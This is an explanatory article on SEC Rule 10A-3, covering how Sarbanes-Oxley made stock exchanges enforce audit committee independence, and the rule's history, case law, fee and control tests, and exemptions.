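# SEC Rule 10A-3: Enforcing Audit Committee Requirements Through Stock Exchange Listing

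## Stock exchanges, audit committees and the problem Congress faced in 2002

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US federal agency that oversees the securities markets, adopted Rule 10A-3 in April 2003 because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress had passed the previous summer, required it to. The rule sets requirements for a company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its financial reporting and outside auditor. Every member must be independent, meaning without certain ties to the company, and the committee must be responsible for hiring and supervising the auditor.

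Rule 10A-3 is unusual because it applies to stock exchanges directly and to companies only indirectly. It directs the exchanges to refuse to list, or to delist, the securities of any company whose audit committee does not meet the rule's requirements. Companies comply because they want to stay listed, so the rule works only if they value their listing.

### What a listing is worth

A stock exchange is a market where investors buy and sell shares under the exchange's rules. An exchange lists a company's securities by admitting them to trading. To be listed, the company (the "issuer") applies, pays fees and agrees to meet the exchange's listing standards. Some standards are numerical, such as a minimum revenue or market value, and others concern how the company governs itself. Two groups, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq, have long dominated US listings. *Let’s NMS with Texas*,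 a law review article, describes the Texas Stock Exchange, which the SEC approved on September 30, 2025, as arguably the most serious challenge to them in recent memory.

Companies want a listing mainly for liquidity, the ease with which a shareholder can sell without pushing the price down. Liquidity is usually measured by the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will take. Investors pay more for shares they can easily sell, so a company with liquid shares can raise new money more cheaply. Companies also need a listing to join the S&P 500 and similar indexes. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, and they sell a company's shares when it loses its listing and drops out.

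An unlisted company can still have public shareholders, but they trade on worse terms. They trade "over the counter", through dealers who quote prices outside any exchange. In *Down and Out in the Stock Market*, Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio (2008) followed companies that the NYSE delisted in 2002 and whose shares kept trading through the Pink Sheets, a quotation service for unlisted stock. They found that spreads tripled as a percentage of price and volatility doubled. They also counted more than 9,000 firms that had left US stock markets since 1995, almost half of them involuntarily.

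Figures like these call for some caution, because companies that lose a listing are often in trouble already and some of the damage would have happened anyway. *Empirical evidence on the effects of delisting from the National Market System* (Chandy, Sarkar and Tripathy, 2004) avoids much of this problem by studying stocks that were delisted because the market had raised its standards, not necessarily because the companies had got worse. Spreads still widened, trading volume fell, and share prices dropped around the announcement. *An Empirical Analysis Of Common Stock Delistings* (1990) had earlier estimated that share prices fall by about 8.5 percent on the day of the announcement. That estimate presumably reflects both the loss of the market and whatever bad news the announcement carried. But even half that fall would be a large loss for a breach that a company can often fix by replacing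 one director.

None of this touches a company that has no listing and does not want one.

### Auditors and the committee that watches them

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and investors have no practical way to check them. An outside auditor, which is an accounting firm, therefore examines the books and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. But the company pays the auditor. If the executives whose figures it examines also choose the firm, set its fee and decide whether to keep it, the auditor risks losing the client by asking awkward questions.

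*Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the SEC release that adopted Rule 10A-3, describes the audit committee's role as reviewing the company's financial reporting, its auditors and its internal controls (the procedures a company uses to catch its own errors and thefts). The committee also gives auditors a place to speak candidly without management present.

Reporting a problem to the audit committee is not much use if its members are the chief executive's subordinates, or consultants who live on the company's fees, because they depend on the person who caused it. The SEC added that managers are under market pressure to show good short-term results, which pay tied to the share price can make worse. In its earlier *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Amending the Audit Committee Requirements* (1999), the SEC reasoned that directors without financial, family or other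 material personal ties to management were more likely to judge the accounts objectively.

The worry went back at least to the 1970s, when the SEC was dealing with a run of illegal or improper payments by US corporations. Executives, including some directors, had made elaborate efforts to hide such payments from auditors and the rest of the board, according to the SEC's *Commission Approves NYSE Rule to Require Independent Audit Committees* (1977). The SEC conceded in the same press release that independent committees would not end all abuse.

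Many companies already had audit committees by choice, though the practice was uneven. A survey by the NYSE (1976) covered 150 companies, fifty from each of three groups ranked by number of shareholders. It found that 81 had an audit committee with at least three outside directors, 35 had a committee with fewer, and 34 had no audit committee. Seven in ten companies in the most widely held group had a committee with at least three outside directors, compared with two in five in the least widely held group.

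### How an exchange makes a rule

US stock exchanges are self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private bodies that write and enforce rules under SEC supervision. The "self" refers to an exchange's members, who are brokers it can fine or expel. Listed companies are not members, so an exchange's power over them comes from its ability to withdraw their listing.

An exchange cannot change its rules alone. It must follow the procedure in Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, now codified in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. The exchange files the proposed change with the SEC, along with a statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC publishes a notice and takes public comments. It has 45 days from publication, or 90 with an extension, to approve the change, disapprove it or open proceedings on whether to disapprove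 it. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses a deadline, the change counts as approved. Some routine changes, including changes to fees, take effect on filing. In November 2026, for example, the SEC (2026) gave notice of an immediately effective change to one exchange's transaction fees.

The SEC must approve an exchange's proposed rule that is consistent with the Exchange Act and the regulations under it, and must disapprove one that is not. It cannot reject a proposal merely because a different rule would have been better.

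Audit committee rules had gone through this process long before 2002. The SEC approved the NYSE's first audit committee rule in March 1977, and the NYSE and Nasdaq both tightened their requirements in 1999. Enron, which was listed on the NYSE, collapsed in December 2001, and WorldCom, which was listed on Nasdaq, collapsed in July 2002. Both companies had audit committees, but the accounting fraud at each had gone on for years.

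The record of the 1999 change shows the procedure's weak points. The NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then ran Nasdaq, had sponsored an expert committee that made ten recommendations in February 1999. The NYSE sent the committee's report and its own suggested rule changes to its listed companies. Most of the companies approved, but the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1999) records that a number of them doubted the recommendations would do much to prevent fraud. The NYSE filed its proposal in September. The SEC published it on October 13 and received 25 comment letters. The NYSE amended the text twice, and the SEC approved it on December 14.

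The new rule required at least three directors with no relationship to the company that might interfere with their independence. In exceptional circumstances, however, the board could seat one recent employee, or one relative of a recent executive, if it disclosed the reasons to shareholders. It could also seat a director who did business with the company if it judged the relationship harmless. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, objected that companies should have no trouble finding truly independent directors. The SEC thought disclosure would be enough protection. It also declined to make the NYSE adopt the clearer definitions Nasdaq had proposed, because it found that the NYSE's version was not inconsistent with the Act.

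### Why the SEC could not simply order it

The SEC probably lacked the power to impose a stricter rule itself.

In the United States, a corporation's internal affairs, such as what its directors may do and how its shareholders vote, are mainly a matter for the state where it is incorporated, which for many large companies is Delaware. Federal securities law dealt mostly with disclosure, meaning what companies must tell investors. When the SEC wanted more than disclosure, it tended to ask for it. The NYSE's 1977 rule began with a May 1976 letter in which SEC chairman Roderick Hills suggested that the exchange might take the lead on audit committees. This approach, which one observer called "regulation by raised eyebrow", depends on the exchange being willing.

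The NYSE had a longstanding rule that listed companies must give each common share one vote. In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share, and the NYSE, instead of enforcing its rule, eventually asked the SEC for permission to relax it. The SEC responded in July 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing the stock of a company that took away or reduced the voting rights of its existing shareholders. Like Rule 10A-3 fifteen years later, it worked by telling exchanges which companies they could list. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged Rule 19c-4 in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and won in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990).

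The dispute was over section 19(c) of the Exchange Act, which lets the SEC amend an exchange's rules on its own initiative. The SEC may do so to ensure that the exchange is fairly run, to bring its rules into line with the Act, or "otherwise in furtherance of the purposes" of the Act. Only the last ground could support Rule 19c-4, so the court had to decide what the Act's purposes were. The SEC's strongest argument relied on section 14, which lets it regulate proxies, the forms through which absent shareholders vote. It argued that Congress had wanted shareholder voting to be fair.

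Judge Williams, writing for the court, answered that one can state a purpose at any level of generality, so a court must read that purpose together with the means Congress chose. In section 14, those means were disclosure and perhaps some control of voting procedure. Rule 19c-4 went further by regulating how many votes each shareholder had, and it forbade certain arrangements even when fully informed shareholders had voted for them.

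The court seems to have been troubled most that the SEC's theory had no stopping point. If fair voting could justify Rule 19c-4, it could also justify federal rules on shareholder quorums, independent directors and independent audit committees, the last of which the court mentioned by name. The SEC could then "establish a federal corporate law by using access to national capital markets" as its means of enforcement. At oral argument, the SEC's lawyer conceded only that further intrusions into state law would present harder cases. The SEC also warned of a race to the bottom, in which exchanges would compete for listings by lowering their voting standards. The court replied that this reasoning, too, could justify overriding all of state corporate law, and that nothing in the statute suggested Congress had intended that.

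The D.C. Circuit held only that the SEC had relied on a power Congress had not given it. If the Commission thought that informed shareholder voting did not work, the court said, it "must turn to Congress". The court accepted that listing standards are exchange rules and that the SEC may review them, and it left open whether some other provision could have supported the rule. It took no position on whether one share, one vote was a good policy or whether the federal government should impose it.

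After 1990, an exchange could propose a governance rule and the SEC could approve it, but the SEC could not be sure it had the power to compel one. The SEC approved the 1999 rule change on that basis. When a commenter complained that the change circumvented state corporate law, the SEC answered that the NYSE was amending its own standards, as it was free to do.

Even rules that an exchange proposes voluntarily now look less secure than they did then. In December 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, voted 9 to 8 to vacate the SEC's approval of board diversity rules that Nasdaq itself had proposed. The court held that the approval violated the Exchange Act, as Cahill's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Approval of Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, explains. A listing standard that Congress has specifically ordered should be much harder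 to attack in this way.

In February 2002 the SEC asked the NYSE and Nasdaq to review their governance standards, and both proposed stricter ones. But because these would have been the exchanges' own rules, an exchange could later have asked the SEC to let it loosen them, as the NYSE had done over voting rights. After *Business Roundtable*, the SEC might have had only weak grounds for refusing.

Congress, unlike the SEC, could create the legal authority it needed. It could impose audit committee requirements on companies directly and let the SEC take violators to court. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act takes this approach elsewhere, for instance in its ban on most personal loans from companies to their executives. Congress could also work through the exchanges, which already had audit committee rules and staff to administer them. It chose the exchanges in section 301 of the Act, although this approach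 reaches only listed companies and relies on businesses that earn fees from the companies they might have to expel.

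## How the order passes from Congress to the SEC to the exchanges

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added subsection 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under it, the SEC "shall, by rule, direct" the exchanges to prohibit the listing of any security of an issuer that fails any of five requirements. These concern the independence of the audit committee's members, its authority over the auditor, its procedures for complaints, its power to hire advisers, and its funding.

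Congress orders the SEC to write a rule, that rule requires the exchanges to write their own, and the exchanges' rules set conditions that companies must meet.

### What Congress decided and what it left to the SEC

The Act required the SEC to adopt a rule that took effect by April 26, 2003, 270 days after the president signed the Act on July 30, 2002. The rule had to give a company an opportunity to correct a breach before its securities were delisted.

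Congress worded the five requirements as if it were addressing companies directly, but the SEC concluded that they apply only to listed companies. The only penalty in the subsection is the loss of a listing. Read alone, the requirement about auditors, for instance, might also bind unlisted companies that file reports with the SEC. It makes the audit committee "of each issuer" directly responsible for appointing and paying the auditor, and section 10A defines "issuer" to include those companies.

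The SEC could exempt "a particular relationship" from the independence criteria, define terms such as "affiliated person", and set the dates by which exchanges and companies had to comply. But it read the rest of the text strictly. Section 10A(m) bars committee members from accepting "any" consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company. Companies and their advisers asked for an exception for trivial sums, which several exchanges allowed at the time. The SEC refused because Congress had written "any" here but had made an exception for small amounts elsewhere in the same Act. It also refused to exempt companies that had listed only bonds, because the listing prohibition covers "any security".

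The SEC was more willing to add requirements where Congress had left gaps. It extended the ban on fees to indirect payments, such as those to a director's spouse or law firm. The Act made companies pay for the committee's auditor and advisers but not for its ordinary running costs, which the SEC added after commenters noted the omission. The Act also gave exchanges no way to learn that a company had stopped complying, so the SEC told them to require companies to report any material breach promptly once an executive officer becomes aware of it.

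Some of the SEC's exemptions covered more than particular relationships. For example, it exempted issuers of asset-backed securities from the entire rule because they are typically pools of assets with no board from which to form a committee. The SEC could grant such exemptions under section 36 of the Exchange Act, which gives it a general power to do so and which it cited among the legal bases for the rule.

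### The rulemaking of 2003

The SEC proposed Rule 10A-3 in January 2003, allowed about a month for comments after publication, and received more than 185. *Summary of Comments*, an SEC staff document (Minton, 2003), lists commenters including General Electric, Toyota, Siemens, the Teamsters union, large pension funds and the European Commission. The three largest US stock markets at the time, the NYSE, Nasdaq and the American Stock Exchange, also commented on the order they would receive.

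The rule's application to foreign companies attracted the most comments. Some countries assign oversight of the auditor to a body outside the board, and Germany puts employees on supervisory boards, so a foreign company could have been unable to comply with both its home country's law and the exchange's rules. The SEC had already proposed exemptions for such conflicts, and it widened several of them.

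Commenters also persuaded the SEC to tie the compliance deadline to companies' annual meetings. The January proposal had required the new standards to be in operation within a year of the final rule's publication, which would have meant by April 2004. Most companies hold their annual meetings, where shareholders elect directors, around that time of year, so a company that needed another independent director might have had to call a special meeting just to elect one.

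| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 30, 2002 | The president signs the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| August 16, 2002 | The NYSE files new governance standards with the SEC |
| October 9, 2002 | Nasdaq files its proposal on independent directors |
| January 8, 2003 | The SEC proposes Rule 10A-3 |
| February 18, 2003 | Comments are due |
| April 25, 2003 | Rule 10A-3 takes effect |
| July 15, 2003 | Last day for exchanges to file rules that comply |
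| November 4, 2003 | The SEC approves the NYSE and Nasdaq rules |
| December 1, 2003 | Last day for the SEC to approve exchanges' rules |
| First annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or October 31, 2004 if earlier | Most listed companies must comply |
| July 31, 2005 | Foreign private issuers and small companies must comply |

A "small" company was a US or Canadian company with less than $25 million in revenue and less than $25 million of shares held by the public. These companies got extra time to comply, but they had to meet the same standard as larger ones because Congress had not distinguished between companies by size and the SEC saw no reason to think that small companies were less prone to fraud.

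The exchanges gained about a month to draft their rules. The SEC gave itself less time to approve them by moving its deadline from January 2004 to December 1, 2003.

Rule 10A-3 took effect one day before the statutory deadline and nine days after its official publication. A federal agency must normally wait 30 days after publication, but the SEC waived the rest of the wait on the ground that Congress had set the date and that nobody had to do anything until July.

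Most of the substantive changes to the proposal made the rule easier to satisfy. The SEC gave newly listed companies longer to assemble an independent committee. It also narrowed who counts as affiliated with a company by removing the proposal's reference to any "designee" of an affiliate. Commenters had pointed out that a controlling shareholder has the votes to elect every director, so every director might count as its designee.

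### Why the SEC set only a minimum

Investor groups wanted the SEC to write a fuller definition of independence. Minton counted ten commenters who favored criteria beyond those in the Act and thirteen who preferred to leave any extra criteria to the exchanges. The Council of Institutional Investors wanted every exchange to use the same definition, warning that different definitions would encourage a race to the bottom. The SEC had made much the same argument about voting rights in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*.

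This time the SEC left additional independence criteria to the exchanges. It reasoned that its own mandate was specific to fees and affiliation. The exchanges already restricted other business and family relationships, and they were tightening those restrictions through rule changes that would need SEC approval. The SEC said it would review the exchanges' rules to make sure they contained appropriate standards overall.

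The federal test depends heavily on those additions because it covers only a director's current relationships with the company and does not count a fixed pension for past service as a fee. A finance chief who retired last month could therefore pass it and join the committee that checks the accounts he or she prepared. The SEC expected the exchanges to prevent this with "look-back" periods, which disqualify a director for some years after a relationship ends.

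Setting a minimum was probably also legally safer. If the SEC had imposed criteria that Congress had not listed, it would have had to justify them under a more general power, as it had tried and failed to do in *Business Roundtable*. A minimum largely addresses the worry about a race to the bottom, because exchanges that compete by relaxing their standards can relax only the requirements they have added to it.

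### What binds an exchange

The current text of *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR requires the rules of each national securities exchange to "prohibit the initial or continued listing" of a noncompliant company's securities. This applies to every exchange registered with the SEC, so a company cannot avoid the requirements by moving its listing from one to another. New exchanges such as the Texas Stock Exchange must enforce the same minimum as the NYSE.

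According to the SEC, there were nine national securities exchanges in 2003, and Nasdaq was not one of them. The National Association of Securities Dealers still ran Nasdaq, whose application to become an exchange was pending. Congress's order covered Nasdaq because it was also directed to "national securities associations." Without those words, companies on one of the two main US markets would have been exempt.

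The order did not cover the Pink Sheets and similar quotation services. These services have no listing standards and no agreements with the companies whose shares they quote, so they had no listings to withhold.

An exchange ordinarily decides whether to propose a rule, but Rule 10A-3 removed that choice by setting a filing deadline. The SEC now also judges filings against section 10A(m) and Rule 10A-3, so it must reject any proposal that falls short of their minimum, whether it sets new standards or loosens existing ones. An exchange could stop requiring independent audit committees only if Congress changed the law or the SEC granted an exemption that the law allows.

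The NYSE and Nasdaq had both filed proposals before the SEC proposed its own rule. Over much of 2003, the NYSE amended its proposal three times and Nasdaq amended its main proposal five times. The SEC (2003) received 68 comment letters on the NYSE's proposal and 24 on Nasdaq's main proposal, and approved both in a single order on November 4, almost four weeks before the deadline.

The NYSE wrote almost no new language on audit committee independence. Its April proposal, published in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2003), adds the requirements of Rule 10A-3(b)(1) to the NYSE's own test of independence. The proposal would have given companies 18 months after SEC approval to meet the new qualifications for committee members, or 30 months if their directors served staggered terms. Because the SEC approved the rules in November 2003, some companies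 would have had until the spring of 2006. The federal deadline for most companies was October 31, 2004, and the approved rules used the federal dates, as FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence* explains. Nasdaq gave companies with staggered boards extra time to meet its other board requirements, but not the audit committee requirements.

Exchanges may still adopt stricter rules than the SEC requires. They may apply the standards to securities that Rule 10A-3 exempts, and they choose how long a company has to correct a breach. The SEC considered fixing that period at 30 or 90 days but decided against it.

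Exchanges cannot excuse a company from the federal requirements. The NYSE's 1999 rule had let a board appoint one recent employee to the audit committee in exceptional circumstances, and other exchanges had similar exceptions. Investors told the SEC that exchanges had applied, or could apply, these exceptions more broadly than intended. The exchanges mostly wanted to keep them. The SEC sided with the investors because Congress had written no such exception. It also announced that it would not consider case-by-case waivers for particular relationships.

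Under its 2003 rules, Nasdaq could waive only the requirements it had added itself. According to FindLaw, a director who failed Nasdaq's own independence test but met the requirements of section 301 could still serve on the audit committee for up to two years in "exceptional and limited circumstances", though not as its chair.

### How the duty reaches a company

The order reaches a company as a condition of listing on an exchange. A company with a consultant on its audit committee has breached a listing standard, and the exchange has to act. The company can replace the director, or give up its listing and keep the committee as it is. Delisting is expensive, but it ends the company's obligations under Rule 10A-3, even if the company still has public shareholders and files reports with the SEC.

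One part of the rule binds companies directly. A listed company that relies on certain exemptions must disclose this to its shareholders, along with its assessment of whether the exemption would materially harm the audit committee's ability to act independently. The SEC already had the power to impose disclosure requirements of this kind.

The indirect route let the federal government influence who sits on a board committee without a general federal law on corporate boards. It also meant the SEC did not have to check thousands of committees itself. Section 10A(m) requires the exchanges to have the rule but specifies little about how strictly they must enforce it.

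### Later laws with the same design

Congress used the same arrangement twice more in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 952 applied it to compensation committees, which set executives' pay. Under the SEC's Rule 10C-1, adopted in 2012, exchanges must require members of these committees to be independent, but each exchange defines independence itself after considering certain factors, such as the fees a director receives from the company. Exchanges therefore have more discretion over compensation committees than over audit committees, for which federal rules set a minimum definition of independence.

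Section 954 of the same act added section 10D to the Exchange Act to deal with executives whose bonuses had depended on figures that turned out to be wrong. The SEC carried it out through Rule 10D-1. A listed company must have and follow a written policy for recovering such pay when it has to correct its accounts. The policy covers pay from the three financial years before the correction became necessary and applies to current and former executives.

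The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023) shows that the exchanges' part of the process worked much as it had twenty years earlier. The NYSE filed its standard in February 2023, four months after the SEC adopted Rule 10D-1, and copied the SEC's text closely. The SEC approved the standard in June, and it took effect in October.

The SEC took more than twelve years to adopt the rule required by Section 954, which set no deadline. Section 301 had given it 270 days to adopt the audit committee rule, and it finished with a day to spare. Without a deadline, an agency can delay for a long time, and the exchanges have nothing to carry out until it acts.

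### A listing standard with no statute behind it

No act of Congress required Nasdaq's board diversity rules, which the SEC approved in August 2021. According to McDermott's *Fifth Circuit Vacates Order Approving Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules*, a listed company had to have at least two diverse directors or explain why it did not. One had to be a woman, and the other a member of an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority or LGBTQ+. The company also had to publish statistics on its board each year.

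These rules were milder than Rule 10A-3, since a company could comply by giving an explanation. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit unanimously upheld the SEC's approval of them in October 2023. The full court of seventeen judges then reheard the case and vacated the approval in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2024).

The majority relied on section 6(b) of the Exchange Act, which, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains, bars an exchange from using its authority under the Act to regulate matters unrelated to the Act's purposes or to the running of the exchange. The SEC argued that investors wanted information about diversity. The court answered that even a disclosure rule needs "some connection to an actual, enumerated purpose of the Act" (quoted in 600 Camp's *Diverse Disclosure*, 2024). It took those purposes to be mainly preventing speculation,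 manipulation and fraud, and promoting competition in the securities markets, and not to include satisfying investors' demand for every kind of information.

Eight judges disagreed, and Cooley PubCo (2024) called the reading strict and suggested that some might call it "pinched". Nasdaq nonetheless said it would not seek further review, according to Dechert's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Nasdaq Diversity Disclosure Rule* (2024).

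The ruling goes further than *Business Roundtable*, because this time the exchange had written the rule and the SEC had only approved it. The question in both cases was whether the rule served the purposes of the Exchange Act. A challenge to Rule 10A-3 on that ground would be very hard to make, because Congress wrote the requirement for independent audit committees into the Act. An opponent could still argue that the SEC had misread section 10A(m) or had failed to justify some detail.

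That protection covers only what Congress ordered. The NYSE standards that the SEC approved in November 2003 also require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an independent committee to nominate new directors. Section 301 mentions neither requirement. Both rest on the same kind of SEC approval as Nasdaq's diversity rules did, and Hunton's *Landmark Fifth Circuit Ruling Further Limits SEC Rulemaking* predicts that the decision will have broad consequences for rules that exchanges make this way. The NYSE would have a better case than Nasdaq had, because independent directors are more obviously connected with preventing fraud, but it would have to make that case in court. It would not have to do so for the core of the audit committee rule, because Congress ordered it.

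## What the rule requires of an audit committee, and whom it exempts

Paragraph (b) of Rule 10A-3 contains the five standards Congress required. One limits who may sit on an audit committee, and the other four give the committee control over matters that executives could otherwise decide.

### What executives give up

The committee must be "directly responsible" for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the company's outside auditor, and the auditor must report directly to it. The statute lists only appointment, compensation and oversight. The SEC added retention and explained that the committee can fire the auditor and has the final say on every audit fee.

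A finance chief therefore cannot credibly threaten to replace an auditor who objects to a figure. If the two disagree over, for example, whether a sale belongs in this year's accounts or next year's, the committee has to settle it. Other parts of section 10A help it do so. The auditor must tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management and which one the auditor prefers. The auditor also needs the committee's advance approval for nearly all permitted non-audit work for the company. These duties apply directly to accounting firms, so they do not depend on whether the client is listed.

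The committee's control over auditors has limits. A company may still let its shareholders vote on the choice of outside auditor, although the committee must make the recommendation. The federal rule also lets internal auditors, the employees who test the company's own controls, keep reporting to management, because the SEC left them out after commenters disagreed about including them. *Audit Committee Guide* (Lipton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's handbook for directors, accepts that in most cases the committee will depend to some extent on the company's finance executives to learn about candidates for outside auditor. Executives therefore probably keep some influence over the choice, although they no longer make it. The handbook recommends running the selection so that the auditor understands that the committee is its client, and comparing the auditor's fee with what similar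 companies pay. A low fee may mean the audit is not thorough enough, and a high one may cast doubt on the auditor's independence.

The standard on complaints also addresses the committee's dependence on management for information. The committee must establish procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints from any source about accounting, internal controls or auditing. Employees must also have a way to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. A few commenters wanted to limit this to employees who work on financial reporting, but the SEC refused because the statute has no such limit. That seems right, because a warehouse worker who sees half-empty trucks leaving on the last day of the quarter may know more about a false sales figure than the accounts department does.

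The SEC did not prescribe a particular procedure for handling complaints, since a company with a dozen employees needs something different from a multinational. The calls for a specific procedure came mainly from consultants and firms that sell complaint services, along with some investors. A drawback of this flexibility is that the rule's text does not appear to stop a committee from letting the company's own lawyers read the complaints first and pass on the ones they consider serious.

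The committee must also have the authority to hire its own lawyers, accountants and other experts without anyone's permission, for example when it suspects the chief executive has falsified the accounts. It does not have to use this authority, and it can still consult the company's regular lawyers.

The chief executive could otherwise undermine that authority by refusing to pay, so the company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's ordinary expenses. The SEC also thought that advisers who relied on management for payment would be less willing to disagree with it. The SEC asked whether it should cap the amount, but set no cap after nearly everyone who answered opposed one. They argued that the members' legal duties to the company and supervision by the rest of the board would prevent extravagance.

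### The ban on fees

These powers are useful only if the committee's members are willing to use them against management. Each member must therefore sit on the company's board and pass two tests of independence, one about fees and one about control.

Under the fee test, a member may not accept, directly or indirectly, "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company or its subsidiaries. This excludes every employee, because a salary is a compensatory fee. Dividends do not count if the company pays them to all holders of the same class of shares. A fixed pension for past service does not count either, even if it rises with the cost of living, but a pension tied to the company's continuing performance does count.

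The ban also exempts pay for serving on the board or its committees, and the rule sets no limit on that pay. A director who depends on a large board fee might find it as hard to challenge management as a consultant who earns the same amount. But Congress wrote the exception into the statute, and directors have to be paid something for their work.

The ban on indirect fees covers payments to a member's spouse, minor children or stepchildren, and adult children or stepchildren who live with the member. It also covers payments to a firm that provides the company with accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services, if the member is a partner or executive officer of the firm or holds a similar position there.

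Suppose a director is a partner in a law firm that the company pays $50,000 a year for advice on its leases. She fails the federal test even if her colleagues do all the work and the firm earns $300 million a year. The SEC wanted to cover partners whose pay the fees could affect, including those who don't provide the service themselves, and it made no exception for small amounts. Nasdaq's general test of independence, which applies to directors whether or not they sit on the audit committee, would permit the payment because its threshold is $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more.

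She can stay on the board, but she has to leave the audit committee unless the company takes its leases to another firm. The SEC did not think this would be a great burden, because the company should be able to find another provider easily if the payment is really trivial.

The test bars even small advisory fees but does not cover much larger payments of other kinds. A director who runs a steel mill can sell the company $50 million of steel and still pass. Any limit on such relationships has to come from the exchanges' own rules. The table applies the federal fee test to some other cases.

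| Situation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The member's wife works part-time in one of the company's shops | Fails | A spouse's wages count, and junior jobs are no exception |
| The member's 30-year-old son, who lives elsewhere, is the company's treasurer | Passes | Adult children count only if they share the member's home |
| The member is an executive officer of a bank that only lends to the company | Passes | Lending is not one of the listed services |
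| The same bank also advises the company on a merger | Fails | Investment banking and financial advice are listed services |
| The member is a junior employee of an accounting firm that advises the company | Passes | The ban covers partners, executive officers and similar positions, but not all staff |
| The member is a limited partner in a consulting firm that advises the company, with no active role in its services | Passes | The rule excludes passive positions of this kind |

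Some of the directors who pass here would fail the exchanges' own tests. The treasurer's father is one of them.

### Control and the 10 percent safe harbor

A member also may not be an "affiliated person" of the company or any of its subsidiaries. The definition in the eCFR covers anyone who controls the company, is under its control, or is under common control with it. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. Whether someone has control depends on the facts of each case, so a company may have to weigh a good deal of evidence to determine whether a large shareholder can serve.

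To spare most people this inquiry, the SEC created a safe harbor. Someone who is not an executive officer of the company, and who owns no more than 10 percent of any class of its voting shares, does not control it for purposes of the rule. (The SEC's release puts the cutoff at "10% or more", but under the text of the rule a holder of exactly 10 percent is safe.)

For example, two investment funds might each have a general partner on the same company's board. One fund holds 9 percent of the company's voting shares, the other holds 15 percent, and neither is an executive officer. The 9 percent fund is within the safe harbor, so it does not control the company, and its partner is not an affiliated person merely because of the fund's stake.

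The 15 percent fund is outside the safe harbor, but the rule expressly creates no presumption that such a holder is an affiliate, so the company has to look at the facts. If the founder owns 55 percent and runs the business, the fund probably does not control the company, and its partner can join the committee. If the other shares are widely scattered, and the fund has a contractual right to name half the board and veto the budget, it may well have control. Its partner would then be ineligible, because the rule automatically treats an affiliate's general partners, managing members, executive officers and employee directors as affiliates.

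An outside director of the fund would not automatically be an affiliate. But the SEC warned that an affiliate could not get around the ban by appointing an agent who acts on its instructions.

The safe harbor's percentage test applies to each class of voting shares separately, so a fund with 9 percent of all the votes is outside the safe harbor if it owns 40 percent of a small class of voting preferred stock. The safe harbor also does not exempt anyone from the fee test. If the fund charges the company for consulting, as some private equity funds do, its general partner fails that test.

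The SEC added the sentence about presumptions because commenters, including the National Venture Capital Association and News Corporation, feared that people would treat 10 percent as a ceiling. An exchange may still impose a firm ceiling. Even where none applies, a cautious board may prefer a candidate who owns no more than 10 percent, to avoid an argument about control. That is unfortunate when the larger shareholder doesn't help run the company, because that shareholder has more to lose from false accounts than most directors do.

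For mutual funds and other investment companies, the rule replaces the affiliation test with one from the Investment Company Act of 1940. That test excludes any "interested person", a broader category meant to cover people with ties to the firms that manage a fund or sell its shares.

### A committee of one, or the whole board

Rule 10A-3 sets no minimum size for the committee, so a single director who passed both tests would satisfy it. However, the NYSE and Nasdaq both require at least three members.

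A company cannot avoid the rule by having no audit committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act added a definition to the Exchange Act that treats the entire board as the audit committee if the company has not formed one. Every director must then be independent, so a chief executive who sits on the board, as most do, would put the company in breach.

Minton records one commenter's complaint that this forces companies to form a separate committee. The commenter wanted the rule to count only the non-executive directors, while three others supported applying it to the full board. The rule does have that effect, at least for companies with an executive on the board. But the SEC was working from Congress's definition, and the commenter's alternative would have let a company meet the standard without giving any group of directors the specific job of overseeing the auditor. A company whose whole board acts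 as its audit committee must disclose this in its annual report.

### Companies with another body or another committee

Most exemptions are for companies that already have another check on the auditor or have no board from which to form a committee.

Several of the exemptions apply only to foreign private issuers. A foreign company has this status unless US investors hold more than half its votes and the company also has most of its executives and directors, most of its assets, or its main administration in the United States.

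Rule 10A-3 lets a foreign company use a board of statutory auditors or a similar body in place of an audit committee if home-country law or listing rules provide for the body and set standards for its independence. Management must not elect the body, and no executive officer may belong to it. As far as local law allows, it must oversee the outside auditor and meet the rule's standards on complaints, advisers and funding. Until April 2003, large Japanese companies had to have a board of statutory auditors, which shareholders elected and which was legally separate from the board of directors. From then on they could choose a system of board committees instead. Italy and Brazil had bodies comparable to the Japanese boards of auditors.

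The SEC accepted that members of these bodies might not meet every part of the American tests. It reasoned that a second body with the same job would be expensive and might conflict with the first over their powers. Some commenters wanted similar relief for foreign companies that did have audit committees, but the SEC refused.

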